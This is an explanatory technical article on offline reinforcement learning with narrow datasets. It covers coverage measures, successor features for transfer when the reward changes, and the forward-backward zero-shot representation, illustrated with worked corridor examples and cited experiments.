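# Narrow offline training data, transfer to new tasks, and ensembles as a remedy in reinforcement learning

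## Offline data, coverage and reuse for a new task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns from rewards which actions to take. Usually it learns by trying actions and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without interacting with the environment. This makes sense where mistakes have serious consequences. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) gives health care, industrial control and driving as examples.

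Offline data often comes from a different task than the one the agent will face. An engineer may have a log of a four-legged robot rolling over and want the robot to walk. If the log contains only a few kinds of behaviour, what the agent learned from it may help very little. One proposed remedy is an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained to make the same prediction from different random starting weights or different samples of the data. Their outputs are combined, for instance by taking the average or the lowest value.

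### States, rewards and values

At each step, the agent chooses an action in the current state, and the environment moves to a next state and returns a number called the reward. The dynamics are the rules that govern how the state changes. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Jeen defines a task by its reward function, so two tasks can share the same robot and physics and differ only in what earns reward.

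Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. The Q-function, or critic, gives the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that can happen after that first action, depending on chance and the policy.

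Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other step earns a reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, stepping right from cell 4 is worth 1, and stepping right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 because the reward comes one step later.

Temporal-difference learning estimates these values from single recorded steps, called transitions, each of which holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Each update moves the current estimate part of the way towards a target. The target is the reward plus γ times the highest current estimate for any action in the next state. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and each update covers half the distance. The step from cell 4 into cell 5 has target 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. The step from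 cell 3 to cell 4 then has target 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. Repeated passes over these two transitions bring the estimates towards 1 and 0.9.

Using an estimate in the target is called bootstrapping, and it causes trouble offline. The target for cell 3 uses the highest estimate at cell 4 over both actions, including a step left that may not appear in the log. A neural network outputs a number for that step anyway. If the number is 3, the target for cell 3 becomes 2.7 instead of 0.9, and no recorded transition corrects it. An online agent would eventually try the step and observe the result.

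### When the reward changes

*Ensemble Successor Representations for Task Generalization in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies training in three stages. An agent first trains on a dataset from one task. The reward function then changes while the dynamics stay the same, and the difference between the two reward functions is called the reward gap. In the last stage, called online fine-tuning, the agent acts in the environment under the new reward and continues to train for a limited number of steps. The simplest case is a four-room maze in which the goal moves to another place.

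Suppose the reward in the corridor moves from cell 5 to cell 1. Stepping left from cell 3 is now worth 0.9, and stepping right is worth 0.729 because the robot must turn round and arrives two steps later. The old critic still assigns 0.9 to stepping right. If the log came from an expert at the old task, it contains no steps to the left.

Someone who knows the new reward function can also recompute the reward of every stored transition, which is called relabelling. This takes almost no computation, but on the expert's corridor log every new reward is zero, because the log contains no transitions from the part of the corridor where the new reward lies. Some methods are designed to carry over knowledge that does not depend on the reward, such as successor representations, which predict future state visits, but they too must learn from whatever the log contains.

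### Measuring coverage

Coverage is a matter of comparing two sets of frequencies. For a policy π, let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of its visits that go to action a in state s:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data distribution that falls on the same pair. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the single-policy concentrability coefficient $C^{\pi}$ as the smallest number for which

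$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{\pi} \quad \text{for every pair } (s,a).$$

Suppose a new policy spends 20% of its visits on one state-action pair, and that pair makes up 0.1% of the data. The ratio for that pair is 0.20 / 0.001 = 200. A log of a million transitions would contain 1,000 records of the pair, while a log of the same size collected by the new policy would contain about 200,000. The coefficient is the largest ratio over all pairs, so here it is at least 200. If the pair were missing from the data, the ratio would be infinite. Larger values mean poorer coverage. The best possible value is 1, which occurs when the policy itself collected the data.

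A larger coefficient means that more data are needed. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse an algorithm that lowers its value estimates where records are few. Except when the data are almost purely expert, their bound on the shortfall from the optimal policy grows with √(C*/N), where C* is the optimal policy's coefficient and N is the number of transitions. With a coefficient of 200 instead of 2, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many transitions. When C* is infinite, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behaviour policy, which collected the data.

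The ratio behind that worst-case statement becomes infinite if the data lacks any state-action pair the policy visits, whether that pair accounts for 20% of the policy's visits or 0.01%. This is sometimes appropriate, because even a rare pair can be essential. Going through a doorway may take one step in a thousand, but everything beyond it depends on that step. In other cases, the missing pair hardly matters. Counting pairs doesn't work in continuous spaces, where a robot almost never repeats the exact same joint angles, so a network has to generalise from similar pairs.

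Tan and Xu (2024), in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, use a measure that allows for this. The Bellman error is the gap between a value estimate and its expected target. For each value function that the learner can represent, they average the squared Bellman error over the pairs that the policy visits and again over the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the first average to the second. It never exceeds the frequency ratio, and it can be much smaller if functions that fit the data also tend to be accurate on nearby pairs.

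Online interaction weakens the coverage requirement further. Tan and Xu put the offline data into the memory of an online learner that explores, and prove a guarantee that holds even when the single-policy coefficient is infinite, because the learner can collect the missing data itself. Their proof assumes the same reward in both stages, so it does not cover cases where the reward changes.

### One good policy or every policy

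Most offline RL theory requires the data to cover one good policy, usually the optimal one for the task at hand. If the reward changes, the data must instead cover a good policy for the new task. The same log from the corridor expert has a coverage coefficient of 1 for the old task and an infinite one for the new task.

The stricter requirement is all-policy coverage, where C is the largest $C^{\pi}$ over all policies. A dataset that meets it can be reused for any future reward, but *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a dataset must be highly exploratory. It also takes a lot of data. The four-room maze of Wang and colleagues has rooms of 4 × 4 cells, so there are 64 cells, not counting the doorways, and 256 state-action pairs with four possible moves per cell. A perfectly even dataset gives each pair 1/256 of the records, so the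 ratio for any policy is at most 256. This dataset covers every task, but if a task repeatedly visits a few pairs, only a small share of the records covers them, whereas data from that task's own expert would have a coefficient of 1.

An engineer who knows which tasks may come up only needs data that cover a good policy for each of them. The coverage required depends on how much the tasks overlap. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected data with an agent that pursued a task reward plus a bonus for exploring, then relabelled the data with rewards for a second task and trained offline again. Data from a two-legged walker that learned to stand were good enough for walking, but data from a simulated cheetah that learned to run forwards failed more clearly for running backwards. The researchers' explanation is that a walker has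 to stand before it can walk, while running forwards and running backwards involve very different states.

### Narrow, small and poor are different faults

Narrow data concentrate on few state-action pairs. They can be plentiful, and the behaviour they record can be excellent.

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) scores datasets separately on quality and coverage. Trajectory quality is the average return (the total discounted reward of an episode), scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found in online training scores 1. State-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size, which controls for dataset size. The study built 150 datasets in six environments and trained nine algorithms on them, for 6,750 runs. Expert data had the highest average quality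 but low coverage, while random data had low quality and higher coverage.

Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, did well when the quality score was high, while deep Q-networks, which apply temporal-difference learning without any safeguard for offline training, needed a high coverage score. All these runs used deterministic environments and mostly discrete actions, and they tested the agent on the task that the data came from, so they don't directly measure transfer to a new task.

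A count of distinct pairs also ignores where the pairs lie. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes two extremes: a fully random policy tries many actions, but only in the states it reaches, while a deterministic policy takes a single action in each state. A random policy's reach can be very limited. A robot that starts in the middle of a corridor, 50 cells from either end, and steps left or right at random needs 2,500 steps on average to reach an end, compared with 50 if it walks straight there. If the reward is at an end, random data from short episodes could include every action in every cell near the middle and still contain no reward.

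Data from poor behaviour can still be useful when the problem has a favourable structure. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained an offline agent on random solutions to scheduling problems and found that coverage mattered more than quality. The paper attributes this to two features of scheduling: the reward arrives at every step and matches the final objective exactly, and all the solution methods take the same number of steps. It also warns that neither the coverage score nor the quality score establishes whether the data support the particular states that a good policy uses, which is the support that matters for a new task.

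### The datasets in the experiments

Experiments in this field mostly use a few kinds of dataset, and the same names recur. The first four are from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Collector | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | One partly trained agent | Middling behaviour, narrow |
| Medium-replay | An agent throughout its training up to medium level | Early failures to middling behaviour |
| Expert | One fully trained agent | Good behaviour, narrow |
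| Replay | An agent throughout its training up to expert level | Early failures to expert behaviour |
| RND | An agent that seeks unfamiliar states | Wide range of states |
| DIAYN | An agent that learns a set of distinct skills | Moderate range of states |
| Random | A policy without training | Varied actions, often close to the start |

Several of these types became standard through *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulated tasks for comparing offline algorithms. Its medium sets each contain a million transitions from an agent whose training was stopped early, at roughly a third of expert performance according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The medium-replay sets are much smaller, with 200,920 transitions for the one-legged hopper and about 101,000 each for the cheetah and the walker, but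 they mix many stages of one agent's learning, while the medium sets record a single policy. D4RL also has a medium-expert mixture and sets of human demonstrations with as few as 25 recordings per task. Its scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert.

D4RL's locomotion datasets come from agents that pursued the same reward researchers later use for testing. Yarats and colleagues built ExORL to study data collected without a task reward. After an agent explores, they relabel its transitions with rewards for a chosen task and train an offline algorithm on the result. They compared nine exploration methods, normally with a million transitions each.

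*Evaluating task-agnostic exploration for fixed-batch learning of arbitrary future tasks* (2019) describes random network distillation (RND) as using two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict that list. The agent's reward is the prediction error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations, so the agent seeks them out. DIAYN ("diversity is all you need") rewards the agent for learning skills that differ from one another. The random collector picks every action with equal probability.

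*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) takes 100,000 transitions from each of these three ExORL sets and rates their state diversity as high for RND, medium for DIAYN and low for random. This is consistent with the earlier finding that random data had higher coverage than expert data, since random behaviour is more varied than an expert's but less varied than that of an agent built to explore. More exploration is not always better. On a task where a robot arm has to reach a target, Yarats and colleagues got the best results from random data, because the exploring agents spent their time moving the arm through positions outside the workspace.

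D4RL and ExORL are both still in use. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests on D4RL's medium and medium-expert datasets and on four ExORL environments, each with four tasks.

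## How the behaviour policy shapes a successor representation

A critic trained on one of these datasets mixes information about where the agent will go with information about how much reward it will find there. If only the reward changes, the information about where the agent will go should still be useful. A successor representation stores this part separately, as the expected discounted number of future visits to each state. But these visits depend on the agent's policy, and an offline dataset records the movements of the behaviour policy.

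*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) proposed the successor representation to help value estimates generalise. Two states should have similar values if similar states tend to follow them. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be neighbours on a map, but an agent starting in one goes on to visit quite different places from an agent starting in the other. Dayan showed that temporal-difference learning can produce representations that capture which states tend to follow each state, and illustrated this with a navigation task.

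### Counting future visits

Let $P^{\pi}$ be a table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step under policy π. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. The successor representation discounts these tables and adds them up:

$$M^{\pi} = I + \gamma P^{\pi} + \gamma^{2}(P^{\pi})^{2} + \cdots = (I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}$$

$I$ is the identity table, which counts the visit to the starting state. To check the last step, multiply the sum by $I-\gamma P^{\pi}$. Every term except $I$ cancels. The entry $M^{\pi}(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ for an agent that starts in $s$. Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying a row by 1 − γ turns it into shares of visits, the quantity behind the coverage coefficient. The value of a state is its row of visits multiplied by the reward in each state:

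$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,s')\,r(s')$$

Take a corridor where $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, and $s_1$ forks to A or B. Both ends are absorbing, meaning that the agent stays there for good and collects that state's reward at every step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the behaviour policy turns to A nine times out of ten. The successor representation is then:

| Start | Visits to $s_0$ | Visits to $s_1$ | Visits to A | Visits to B |
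|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 1 | 0.9 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| $s_1$ | 0 | 1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that has reached B makes ten discounted visits to it. From $s_0$, the agent reaches B with probability 0.1 and takes two steps to get there, which adds a discount factor of 0.81. The expected number of discounted visits to B from $s_0$ is therefore 10 × 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.81.

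Some papers start counting at the next state instead. For example, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) uses $M^{\pi}=P(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}$, where $P$ holds the transition probabilities for each state and action. Under that convention the 0.81 becomes 0.9, but the best action stays the same.

The agent can learn M without knowing the transition probabilities, because M obeys a Bellman equation just as a value function does:

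$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{1}[s=s'] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[M^{\pi}(s_{\text{next}},s')\right]$$

The first term is 1 if $s$ and $s'$ are the same state and 0 otherwise. After each recorded step, temporal-difference learning moves the whole row for $s$ part of the way towards this target, without using any rewards. Suppose the agent has already learned the rows for A and B. A step from $s_1$ to A gives the target (0, 1, 9, 0), and a step from $s_1$ to B gives (0, 1, 0, 9). With nine steps to A and one to B, the targets average to (0, 1, 8.1, 0.9), the row in the table.

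*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes M as a compilation of the transition table. M replaces individual transitions with long-run totals, so evaluating a new reward takes one multiplication instead of a simulation of the future. But this makes M less flexible. The row for $s_1$ contains 0.9 visits to B, but it doesn't show which action leads there or what would happen if the agent always took that action.

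### From states to features

In continuous spaces, a table of visits is as impractical as a count of state-action pairs. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of states with a shorter list of features φ, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a target. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r=\phi^{\top}w$. Substituting this into the definition of the Q-function gives

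$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi_0+\gamma\phi_1+\gamma^{2}\phi_2+\cdots\right]^{\top}w=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w$$

The expected discounted sum of features, $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$, is what the paper calls successor features. They obey their own Bellman equation, in which the features take the place of the reward:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\psi^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

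Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action π chooses there. If φ marks the current state with a 1 and all others with a 0, ψ lists the expected visits to each state after a given first action. At the fork, ψ for turning to B is (0, 1, 0, 9).

When the reward changes, the agent can keep ψ and fit a new w to observed rewards by ordinary regression, which means estimating a few numbers instead of retraining a network. The features must be able to express the new reward. Such features always exist in principle, as Barreto and colleagues point out, because one of them could be the reward itself, but an engineer who doesn't know the next task may not choose them. For example, features that record how fast a robot's body rotates cannot express a reward for moving forwards. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) later extended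 the performance guarantees to rewards outside the span of the features.

### A new w evaluates the old policy

Suppose the reward moves from A to B, so that each step in B earns 1 and every other step earns 0. The new weights are w = (0, 0, 0, 1), and the value at $s_0$ is 0.81. The best possible value is 8.1, for an agent that always turns to B. The figure of 0.81 is exact for a policy that turns to B one time in ten, so more episodes from that policy would not bring it closer to 8.1.

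The agent does not have to keep following that policy. Under the new weights, turning to A at the fork is worth 0 and turning to B is worth 9. A greedy step, which picks the action with the highest Q-value, selects B, so an agent that starts in $s_0$ now earns the full 8.1 without learning anything new about the environment. Comparing the actions requires successor features for each one, because the state-only table has a single row for $s_1$.

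One greedy step is enough here because only one decision matters. If $s_0$ also had an exit to another absorbing state, C, where each step earns 0.2, taking it would be worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. Continuing to the fork would still have a value of 0.81, because that value is calculated for the old policy, which turns the wrong way at $s_1$ nine times out of ten. The greedy agent would therefore take the exit and earn 1.8 instead of 8.1. To find the better route, it would have to learn new successor features for a policy that turns to B at the fork, and then compare the actions at $s_0$ again. Replacing w allows one round of improvement without retraining, but further rounds need more training on ψ.

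Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping successor features for several policies. In generalised policy improvement, the agent evaluates every stored policy under the new reward and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. It can be better than all of them, since different stored policies may be best in different states. In the corridor with the exit, a stored policy that always turns to B would raise the value of continuing from 0.81 to 8.1, and the agent would go the right way immediately. An offline dataset from a single task may provide only one policy to store, and the method is then the same as the ordinary greedy step.

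The paper also bounds how much worse this policy can be than the best policy for the new task:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\right)$$

The norm measures the distance from the new task's weights to those of the closest task with a stored policy. $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of a feature vector, and ε is the largest error in any of the value estimates. For the fork, moving the reward from A to B changes w by √2. Even with ε = 0, the bound is about 28, which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 10. The bound is informative only when the new task closely resembles an old one.

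In offline training, ε is the bigger concern because the theorem requires the error to stay below ε for every state and action, including actions that the dataset does not contain. If the behaviour policy always turned to A, nothing limits the error for turning to B.

Barreto and colleagues report good transfer between rewards, but their experiments do not test this case because the agents collected new data throughout and could try whatever their earlier data lacked. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms picking up objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 transitions, for 250 tasks in a row. Its average return was more than twice that of a method that reuses old policies, and that method's return was roughly twice that of Q-learning. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on four of twelve targets also improved on the other eight.

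In their four-room maze, Wang and colleagues trained a successor-representation agent offline and compared it with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that learns values for a single reward. Both learned correct values for the original goal. After the goal moved, IQL failed to learn the new values, while the successor-representation agent found an effective policy after a few steps of online fine-tuning. So separating dynamics from reward can help after offline training too, at least in a small maze.

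### When the best policy changes

In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) construct two small environments with identical transitions but different rewards for two of them. The different rewards change the best action in the second state, which also changes the successor features ψ of the first state. Likewise, in the corridor, the row for $s_0$ is (1, 0.9, 8.1, 0) if the best policy always turns to A and (1, 0.9, 0, 8.1) if it always turns to B. They conclude that successor features learned for one optimal policy can only serve as a starting point for the next, and that the agent must then adjust them.

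Their experiments suggest that the starting point is often useful. An agent learned to reach a goal that moved at regular intervals in a 10 × 10 grid. When the start and goal moved by one cell, an agent that kept ψ and reset w recovered much faster than one that relearned everything. In a harder test, the goal rotated through the four corners. The agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for fitted Q-iteration, which learns the Q-function directly.

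In the harder test, the agents returned to almost entirely random actions each time the reward changed, then gradually reduced the randomness to 10%. When Lehnert and colleagues kept the randomness at 30% instead, the agent with successor features learned to reach the goal in the first corner but ran out of time once the goal moved. That run also limited episodes to 200 steps instead of 4,000, so exploration may not fully explain the failure. The researchers credit the random phase with smoothing the change from one reward to the next, but an offline agent has no such phase until it begins to act.

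The same dependence on the policy complicates a theoretical argument by Wang and colleagues. They bound the gap between the fine-tuned values and the best values for the new task by two terms. The first covers errors in w. The second depends on the distance between the pre-trained ψ and the ψ of the new optimal policy, and they bound that distance by the error in the estimated dynamics. At the fork, an agent could know the dynamics perfectly and have exact successor features for always turning to A, yet its row for $s_0$ would still be 8.1 + 8.1 = 16.2 away from the row for always turning to B. The bound can hold only if "dynamics" includes the policy's choices as well as the environment's rules. Learning more about the environment therefore does not close the gap unless the agent also learns ψ for a better policy.

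### What the dataset determines

The behaviour policy can influence which policy ψ predicts, how much weight each transition carries in training, and which state-action pairs are missing from the data. These effects have different remedies.

The target for $\psi(s,a)$ includes ψ for an action in the next state, and ψ predicts the future under whichever policy chose that action. The learner can use the logged action, which the behaviour policy chose, or keep the same transitions and use an action chosen by another policy. Touati and colleagues do the latter to train successor features for a family of policies. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) returns to predicting the future under the behaviour policy only and then derives new policies from that prediction, much like the greedy step at the fork. It uses a version of the forward-backward representation,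 which learns expected visits as a product of two networks.

Whichever policy the learner predicts, the training loss is an average over the dataset, so common transitions count for more. In a table this hardly matters after enough updates, because each pair has its own entry. A neural network shares its weights between pairs, so it may not be able to fit them all accurately. Errors of 5 on pairs that make up 1% of the data add 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 to the average squared error, the same as errors of 0.5 on every pair. Training therefore does little to make the network accurate on rare pairs, even when the new task depends on them. The regression for w has the same weakness if it uses the old dataset, since it fits the reward best in the states that the behaviour policy visited most.

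Weighting cannot help with a state-action pair that is missing from the dataset. The table compares logs from the fork under a new reward of 1 per step at B. The logs differ only in how often the behaviour policy turned to B.

| Turns to B in the log | Value at $s_0$ under the logged policy | Value at $s_0$ after one greedy step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No reliable estimate of the turn to B |
| 10% | 0.81 | 8.1 |
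| 50% | 4.05 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The values under the logged policy rise steadily, but the result of the greedy step depends only on whether the log contains the turn to B. The corridor has no randomness, so a single recorded turn shows where it leads, whereas in a noisy environment the agent would need many. If the log has no such turn, a table that starts at zero keeps predicting no visits to B, so both actions look worthless. A network's estimate for the turn is then arbitrary, since it depends on the starting weights and on how the network generalises from the turn to A.

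Whether this error spreads depends on the policy that ψ predicts. If the next actions come from the recorded data, the target for $s_0$ uses only the turn to A, and the error stays at $s_1$ until the agent makes its greedy choice. If they come from a policy that prefers the turn to B, the target for $s_0$ includes the arbitrary estimate for that turn, and bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states. Predicting the behaviour policy is safer in this respect, but it limits the agent to one step of policy improvement.

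*Towards Adapting Contrastive RL to the Offline Setting*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, identifies a further problem, a failure in offline-to-online adaptation caused by training successor features on data from several policies. Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates future visits by training a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states picked at random. The paper reproduces the failure in small tabular problems and in continuous, high-dimensional ones, and offers it as a partial explanation for why the basic contrastive method does not scale in the offline setting.

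Mixing data from different agents can give misleading predictions. Suppose the corridor has two entrances, both leading to $s_1$. One agent always enters from the left and turns to A, and another always enters from the right and turns to B. If they contribute equal amounts of data, temporal-difference learning with the recorded actions predicts that an agent from the left will reach B half the time, although neither agent behaved like that. A reward at B is then worth 4.05 at the left entrance. A method that learns from whole recorded episodes would predict that an agent from the left never reaches B, and would miss the option of turning to B. In either case, the dataset is enough to find the best route if the learner chooses its next actions itself.

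### From rolling to walking on four datasets

To test how much the dataset matters in a harder environment, Wang and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on offline data for rolling, then fine-tuned it online with a reward for walking. They used the medium, medium-replay, expert and replay datasets and repeated the training with five random seeds. The agent learned successor features offline, without an ensemble, then adapted its critic and policy online. Because bootstrapping affects both ψ and the critic, the researchers guarded against overestimation by using the lower of two critic estimates in each target and adding layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals and keeps its outputs from growing too large.

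On the new task, walking, agents that started from replay or medium-replay data did better than those that started from expert or medium data. The paper shows this in learning curves, without a table of scores. On the original task, rolling, agents trained on replay data also tended to do better than those trained on expert data.

Wang and colleagues attribute the order of the datasets on the walking task to coverage, with more diverse data leading to better representations. The order is hard to explain by the quality of the recorded behaviour. If the results depended on skill at the old task, the expert data should have done best, and medium data should have beaten medium-replay data, which include the agent's early failures.

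Dataset size is a less likely explanation here than in D4RL, where the replay sets are much smaller than the medium sets. The quadruped data come from *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which reports 1,000 episodes for every dataset. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so each dataset should contain about a million transitions. The actual sizes may differ, because the size of a medium-replay dataset normally depends on how quickly the agent reached medium level.

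A replay dataset contains more policies than an expert dataset, and probably also more states and more actions in each state. Wang and colleagues classify the datasets by how they were collected and do not report a coverage score for this comparison, so the experiment can't show which of these differences helped. Some early attempts at rolling may also have looked like walking, in which case overlap with the new task would matter more than diversity in general.

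The agents also carried different critics and policies over to the new task, along with ψ, and the replay agent was already better at rolling than the expert agent. A test of the representation alone would give every agent a fresh critic and policy for walking and vary only ψ. The comparison also covers only one pair of tasks in one direction, from rolling to walking, while the paper's main quadruped experiments go from walking to rolling.

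The advantage of replay data is compatible with the workshop paper's finding that mixed data cause failures, probably because the successor features of Wang and colleagues take their next action from the policy that the agent is learning. The mixture then supplies transitions from many situations without determining which policy's behaviour ψ predicts. Nobody has tested this explanation on the quadruped, but one could train on the same replay data twice, once with the recorded next actions and once with the agent's own.

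The collection that supplied the quadruped data also includes a random dataset, which Wang and colleagues left out of their comparison. It would have been informative because it contains varied actions but no skilled rolling. If training on it had transferred well to walking, the case for coverage would be stronger. If not, the benefit of replay data would seem to depend on seeing some competent behaviour along with the failures.

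## What narrow data do to representations trained for every task

Successor features for one policy allow one round of improvement when the reward changes, but further rounds need more training. Zero-shot reinforcement learning moves all of this training to the start. The agent learns from transitions without rewards and, when later given a reward, has to produce a good policy without further learning or planning. The forward-backward representation (FB) does this by predicting the future state visits of a family of policies, one for each possible task.

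Jeen reports that such methods reach about 80% of the performance of the best single-task methods on large, varied datasets. Historical records are usually smaller and more uniform, because the controllers that produced them were performing a task rather than exploring.

### One pair of networks for every reward

In continuous spaces, the counterpart of the table of visits is the successor measure $M^{\pi}(s,a,X)$. It is the expected discounted number of visits to a set of states X after taking action a in state s and then following π, counted from the next state onwards. FB approximates it with two neural networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and outputs d numbers. The backward network B takes a single state and also outputs d numbers. For the policy $\pi_z$ that belongs to z,

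$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds_+)\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s_+)\,\rho(ds_+)$$

Here ρ is a reference distribution over states, normally the dataset. If a small region holds 1% of the data and the dot product there is 50, the predicted number of discounted visits to that region is 0.5.

Multiplying visits by rewards gives the Q-function:

$$Q^{\pi_z}(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_+\sim\rho}\left[r(s_+)B(s_+)\right]$$

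Only the average on the right depends on the reward. FB uses this average as the task vector, and the policy takes the action with the highest value:

$$z=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right],\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

So z both selects the policy whose visits F predicts and weights those visits by their reward. To find z for a new task, an engineer takes up to 10,000 states with known rewards, multiplies each B(s) by its reward and averages the results, without changing the networks.

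In the earlier five-cell corridor, suppose the episode ends at either end, each cell holds a fifth of the data, and B(s) has a 1 in the cell's position and 0 elsewhere. For a reward of 1 in cell 1, z is (0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0). A step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, after which $\pi_z$ goes back to cell 1. The discounted visits to cells 1 to 5 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. Dividing them by each cell's share of the data, 0.2, gives F = (3.645, 4.05, 4.5, 5, 0), and the dot product with z is 0.729, the correct value. The successor features of the old policy, which always steps right, would give 0. FB needs no second round of improvement here because F already predicts the visits of a policy suited to the new reward.

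Real problems have far more states than d, which was 50 in most of the FB experiments below and 100 in a maze. The networks therefore have to compress, so z loses any part of the reward that the outputs of B cannot express.

### Learning from single transitions

Like the table of visits, the successor measure obeys a Bellman equation: it equals one visit to the next state s′ plus γ times the visits that follow from there. FB minimises the squared difference between the two sides, which works out as

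$$\mathcal{L}_{FB}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s_+)-\gamma\bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)^{\top}\bar B(s_+)\right)^2\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\right]$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which serve as targets, and $s_+$ is a separate random draw from the dataset. The squared term pulls the prediction for $s_+$ towards γ times the prediction from s′, the state that came next. The last term comes from the single visit to s′ and raises the predicted visits to that state. When one expands the square, this visit multiplies the prediction only where $s_+$ equals s′, and the other terms containing it do not depend on the networks being trained.

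Each update uses new task vectors, half drawn uniformly from a sphere and half computed as B(s) for states s in the dataset. A third network, the actor, learns to output actions with a high $F^{\top}z$, because the agent cannot search through all continuous actions at every step.

### Every task can call up a missing action

The dataset supplies s, a, s′ and $s_+$ in this loss, but the action $\pi_z(s')$ comes from the actor. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, trace FB's failure on small and uniform datasets to this action. The actor comes to favour actions whose values are overestimated, and bootstrapping spreads the error, as in an ordinary critic. FB is exposed to this problem through a different policy for each z, whereas a single-task critic has only one policy.

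If a corridor log contains only steps to the right, a task vector for cell 1 requires steps to the left, which the log lacks. An inflated value for a step left can also make the old task's policy choose the wrong action. All tasks share the weights of F and B, so an update towards a wrong target for one task can change the predictions for others.

In a simulated maze, the researchers trained FB on data from the RND explorer and from random actions, using datasets of several sizes. FB's predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller or less varied, but the resulting policies earned low returns.

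The agent moves a point mass through the maze by tilting it along two axes. To isolate the effect of missing actions, the researchers then deleted every transition with a tilt to the left from the RND data. The remaining data were still enough to reach two goals from the upper left corner. After a million training steps, even the best FB runs reached neither goal. A version of FB with a penalty on unrecorded actions reached both, so FB failed because of how it treated the missing actions, not because the data lacked information.

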